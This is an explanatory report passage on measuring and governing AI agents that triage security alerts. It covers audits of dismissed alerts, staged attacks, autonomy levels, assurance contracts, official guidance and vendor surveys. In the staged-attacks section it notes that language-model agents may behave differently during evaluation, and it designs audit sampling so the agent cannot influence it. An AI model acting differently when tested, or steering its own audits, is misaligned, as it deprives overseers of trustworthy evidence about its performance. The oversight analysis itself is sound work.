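A high overall accuracy is no substitute for a low miss rate. Consider two invented agents that each handle 100,000 alerts, of which 200 are attacks:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks | 100 | 2 |
| False alarms | 0 | 500 |
| Overall accuracy | 99.9% | 99.5% |

Agent A is more accurate but misses half the attacks. A company should therefore report missed attacks and false alarms separately, with the number of cases used to calculate each rate.

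### Auditing dismissed alerts

Analysts who review only the alerts an agent escalates will never see the attacks it dismissed. The company also has to investigate some dismissed alerts, using records that the agent didn't select. A program outside the agent should choose which dismissed alerts to investigate, so that the agent can't influence the sample.

A small random sample can be falsely reassuring. Suppose auditors investigate 300 dismissed alerts and find no attacks. If 0.2 per cent of alerts are attacks, an agent that dismissed every alert would pass this audit 55 per cent of the time. At that rate, 100,000 alerts would include about 200 attacks. To show that the agent misses fewer than 1 per cent of attacks, auditors would therefore have to show that there are fewer than about two per 100,000 dismissals, which would take a sample of about 150,000 dismissals.

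Auditors can find more mistakes for the same effort by concentrating on risky dismissals. These might include alerts on critical servers, verdicts that followed empty searches, and verdicts that rest on a single source. Suppose the agent dismisses 100,000 alerts in a quarter, and 5,000 of them are in this riskier group:

| Group | Dismissals | Audited | Missed attacks found | Estimated missed attacks |
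|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier | 5,000 | 1,000 | 3 | 15 |
| Others | 95,000 | 950 | 0 | 0, but possibly up to 300 |

Each attack found in the riskier group counts as five, because auditors checked one dismissal in five. The limit of 300 for the other group is so high that it rules out almost nothing, since the company would expect fewer attacks than that in the whole quarter. At ten minutes a check, the audit would take 325 hours, or about 25 hours a week.

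Audits like this can't prove that the miss rate is low, but they can reveal a common type of mistake or a sharp decline in the agent's performance. Whenever the company confirms a break-in, however it was discovered, it should also check whether the agent had closed an earlier alert about the same intruder.

### Staged attacks

A company that can't wait for 300 real attacks can stage some. It knows the right answer to each, so every attack the agent dismisses is a confirmed miss. The test is most realistic if a tester carries out the attack on the company's systems, because that also tests the sensors and the log collector, whereas inserting a ready-made alert into the queue tests only the agent.

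The result depends on which attacks the company stages. If $w_k$ is the share of real attacks that are of type $k$ and $m_k$ is the agent's miss rate for that type, its overall miss rate is

$$m = \sum_k w_k m_k.$$

Suppose a company stages 270 web scans and 30 logins with stolen passwords. The agent catches every scan but misses six of the logins, so it misses 2 per cent of the staged attacks. If half the real attacks use stolen passwords, its miss rate in practice will be about 10 per cent. Even if it had caught all 30 logins, the upper bound on its miss rate for those logins would still be nearly 10 per cent.

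Staged attacks may also be easier to recognise than real ones, because testers tend to reuse accounts and tools, work in office hours and choose methods they already know. ASD's ACSC warns that agents based on language models may behave differently during an evaluation. Staged attacks are therefore better for finding weaknesses than for proving that none remain. An agent that misses a simple staged theft isn't ready to close such alerts alone, but catching it doesn't prove that the agent is ready.

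### When a track record expires

A track record describes one model with particular tools, instructions and data, facing the attackers of that period. A change in any of these can make it a poor guide:

| Change | How it could invalidate the record |
|---|---|
| Model | The new model makes different mistakes |
| Tools or instructions | A lower limit on searches stops the agent before it finds the decisive record |
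| Data sources | The company moves payroll to a cloud service whose logs the agent can't read |
| Attackers | Intruders learn that the agent accepts anything that looks like a backup |

Changing the model alone can matter a great deal, as AIDA's many extra false alarms with Gemma4 31B showed.

A company can rerun its saved cases whenever it changes the model or the instructions. At AIDA's speed and price, 300 cases would take about an hour and cost about $33. The company should keep adding new cases, because engineers who adjust the agent until it passes the old ones may be improving it only on those cases. If the model is hosted, the company also needs to record the exact version so that it notices when the provider changes the model.

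Attackers change tactics without warning, so results have to trigger some reviews of the agent's permission to act without approval. A confirmed missed attack should prompt a review, as should a rise in errors found by audits. A sudden shift in the share of alerts the agent dismisses is a weaker sign of trouble, but it appears much sooner. If the agent normally dismisses 98 per cent of alerts and begins dismissing 99.5 per cent, the company should find out why before the next scheduled audit.

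Reopening the decision doesn't always require starting again. A replay may be enough after a small change to the instructions, but after a change of model it makes sense to return to approvals, or to running the agent alongside people, until the new version has its own record.

### An assurance contract for each level

Bilal and colleagues propose attaching a set of duties, which they call an assurance contract, to each of their four levels of autonomy. For level $k$, they write it as

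$$\mathcal{C}_k = (\mathcal{T}_k, \mathcal{R}_k, \mathcal{G}_k, \mathcal{U}_k, \mathcal{B}_k),$$

where the terms are the permitted tools, the required evidence, the gates, the duties for rollout, rollback and audit, and the budgets. The main requirements are:

| Level | Permitted tools | Required evidence | Gates | Rollout and audit | Budgets and success criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only assistant | Search and summaries | Observations linked to sources | Redaction, citations, rate limits | Evidence trace | Few false citations, limited tool calls |
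| Analyst | Diagnosis tools as well | Rival hypotheses, checks for contradictions | Stop rules, no unsupervised changes | Report that includes rejected hypotheses | Correct causes, calibrated uncertainty, limited time |
| Planner with limited powers to act | Proposals and approved safe actions | The exact change, its preconditions, a risk estimate, evidence for the rollback | Checks of policy and invariants | Staged rollout, rollback plan, signed record | No violations, quick rollback |
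| Continuous controller | Continuous action within a narrow range | Continuous monitoring, evidence of recovery | Strict limits, automatic rollback | Signed action log, scheduled audits | Faster recovery, limits on how often it acts |

An investigation satisfies the contract if it contains the required evidence, stays within budget, sends every executed action through the gate, and meets the rollout and audit duties. A company can check this on every alert, so it can collect data without waiting for attacks. At 100 alerts a day, it would have 300 results in three days. But an agent can follow the procedure and still misread the evidence, so the company still needs to measure the agent's miss rate.

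Bilal and colleagues also suggest scoring the risk of a proposed network change $\Delta$:

$$\text{Risk}(\Delta) = \alpha\,\text{Blast}(\Delta) + \beta\,\text{Novelty}(\Delta) + \gamma\,(1 - \text{Coverage}(\Delta)).$$

The score rises with the number of systems the change could affect, how much it differs from changes known to be safe, and the share of it that tests don't cover. An agent could act only when the score is below the threshold for that agent's level. In the slow-release case, returning one service to a version that ran yesterday would score low, while rewriting how the shop stores orders would score high. Each organisation has to choose its own weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and a badly chosen weight could let a dangerous change through.

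The survey suggests that published evidence becomes weaker as agents gain authority. Evidence for the read-only assistant and five of the seven analysts came from production use. Only one of the five planners had evidence from an operational case, and the other four had only controlled tests. No test of the 13 systems covered the full chain from proposal through independent verification and execution to rollback.

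A company can therefore draw on published experience when it lets an agent read and diagnose, but it will have to produce most of the evidence itself before letting the agent make changes. Bilal and colleagues caution that these counts are small. They also present the contract as a proposed template, and nobody has shown that organisations using it have fewer failures.

### The Security Autonomy Matrix

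Lenny Zeltser's Security Autonomy Matrix (2026), which he summarises for the training organisation SANS, sets authority for each kind of action instead of for the agent as a whole. It groups actions into five classes (read, write, send, spend and delete) and gives each class one of five levels:

- **Manual:** a person does all the work.
- **Advisory:** the AI recommends an action and a person carries it out.
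- **Supervised:** the AI acts after a person approves each action.
- **Conditional:** the AI acts within set limits and a person handles exceptions.
- **Independent:** the AI acts and a person audits afterwards.

Zeltser considers the step from Supervised to Conditional the largest increase in authority, because the agent no longer needs approval for each action.

The matrix has one row for each workflow where a mistake could be damaging or hard to reverse. The row below, set out vertically, covers an agent that removes phishing emails. It uses Zeltser's examples and fills the gaps with invented details.

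| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Workflow | Removing phishing messages from staff mailboxes |
| Autonomy | Read mailboxes: Independent. Quarantine messages: Conditional. Delete permanently: Supervised |
| Accountable person | Head of email security |
| Gate | A person approves each permanent deletion, and an administrator can restore quarantined messages |
| Residual risk | An urgent legitimate message may sit in quarantine unnoticed |
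| Reevaluation trigger | Two legitimate messages wrongly removed in a quarter, a significant change of model, or 31 March 2027 |

A company can give an agent more freedom by replacing a permanent action with a reversible one. For example, an administrator can restore a quarantined message, so the agent can handle routine removals without approval on less evidence than permanent deletion would require.

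A fixed trigger of two errors is stricter when the agent removes more messages. If it removes 200 messages a quarter, two errors are a rate of 1 per cent. If it removes 10,000 and is wrong on average only once in 10,000, it will still reach two errors in about one in four quarters. The trigger also depends on staff noticing that a message is missing, so the company should check a sample of the quarantine.

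Zeltser would let an agent act alone only when people can reverse a mistake before the damage spreads. When an agent closes alerts, the time needed to reverse a mistake has to include the time needed to discover it, which may be weeks even though reopening an alert takes seconds.

The matrix names an accountable person and sets an expiry date, neither of which is among the five parts of the assurance contract. The contract is more specific about the evidence an agent must collect before it acts. A company could use both by writing a contract for each level in the matrix. It would still have to decide how long an agent's record must be, because Zeltser says agents earn autonomy through their record but doesn't say how many cases that takes.

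### What official guidance asks for

The joint guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand is more restrictive than either scheme. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Before an agent acts, it asks organisations to:

- classify the agent's actions by their likely impact, the probability of harm and whether anyone can reverse them;
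- require a person's approval before any high-impact action, with system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records among its examples;
- have the system's designers or operators, and not the agent, decide when approval is necessary;
- make the agent stop and call a person when it is uncertain;
- hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

The guidance suggests approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and by a person as well for actions with high stakes. Using several agents may provide less protection than expected, because different models often make the same mistakes.

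Read strictly, the advice on low-risk tasks would rule out much of the work this technology already does, since payroll logs are sensitive and isolating a server isn't low-risk. Yet the guidance also sets conditions for high-impact actions, which suggests that it is also meant for organisations that go further.

It gives no acceptable error rate or minimum number of test cases. It acknowledges that methods for evaluating agents are still developing and that their gaps can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". An organisation that follows all of this advice therefore still has to decide for itself how much evidence is enough.

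### What organisations do

Many security teams use AI without formal rules for checking it. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) found that 79 per cent of 444 respondents used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36 per cent had made them part of a defined workflow. The other users mostly worked with the tools individually, without consistent validation. These teams would have trouble building a track record because they have no fixed procedure to measure.

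Figures on independent action come mainly from vendors. Darktrace, which sells AI security products, reports that 14 per cent of security professionals let AI take some remedial actions alone. The Cloud Security Alliance gives the survey's sample as more than 1,500. The answers varied by role, according to Darktrace's *Chapter 3*:

| Respondents | AI can act independently | AI acts with human approval | AI only recommends |
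|---|---|---|---|
| All | 14% | 70% | 13% |
| Security architects | 9% | 61% | 25% |
| Threat analysts | 9% | 58% | 27% |

Eighteen per cent of executives said their AI had this much freedom, twice the share among analysts. Some of them may be mistaken about their own organisations. *Trust, Then Autonomy* (2026) points out that vendors also use the word "autonomous" for products that need a person for every action, which may add to the confusion.

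Other vendors' surveys also show more interest in agents than readiness to rely on them. In Kohgadai's survey of 250 people for Prophet Security, 40 per cent used AI in their SOC and another 56 per cent were evaluating or piloting it. Strike48's *The State of Agentic Security 2026* reports that 84 per cent of 100 security leaders thought agents should do first-level analysis, but only 22 per cent were ready to automate the basic tasks of that analysis.

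Practitioners have some reason for caution. Zenity's *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, a vendor's page about a SANS survey of 536 practitioners, says that 63 per cent reported significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats, up from 45 per cent a year earlier. Kiteworks' *2026 Survey*, also a vendor's page, reports that AI guidance had misled two-thirds of practitioners at least once in the past year. Both figures are shares of practitioners, so they don't show how often AI is wrong. A person who consults AI 50 times a day has many more chances to be misled than one who uses it once a week.

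Teams tend to automate actions that are narrow and easy to undo. Kohgadai (2026), in *Automated Remediation in the SOC*, writes that a team can let phishing quarantine run unattended for years, but attempts to extend this automation to ending sessions or isolating machines often stall as exceptions multiply. This is a vendor's observation, though it fits the difference in evidence the actions require. A busy mail system can produce 300 quarantined messages in days, while 300 isolations may take years.

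Published accounts of deployments seldom include the figures another company would need. The Exaforce article in Help Net Security describes teams that require approval at first, then gradually let the AI act within limits on the types of alert it has handled accurately. Its main example is Invisible Technologies, a customer that, by the vendor's figures, cut its average investigation time by 95 per cent and saved the work of more than six full-time employees. The article doesn't include the number of attacks the system missed or the number of dismissed alerts that anyone audited.
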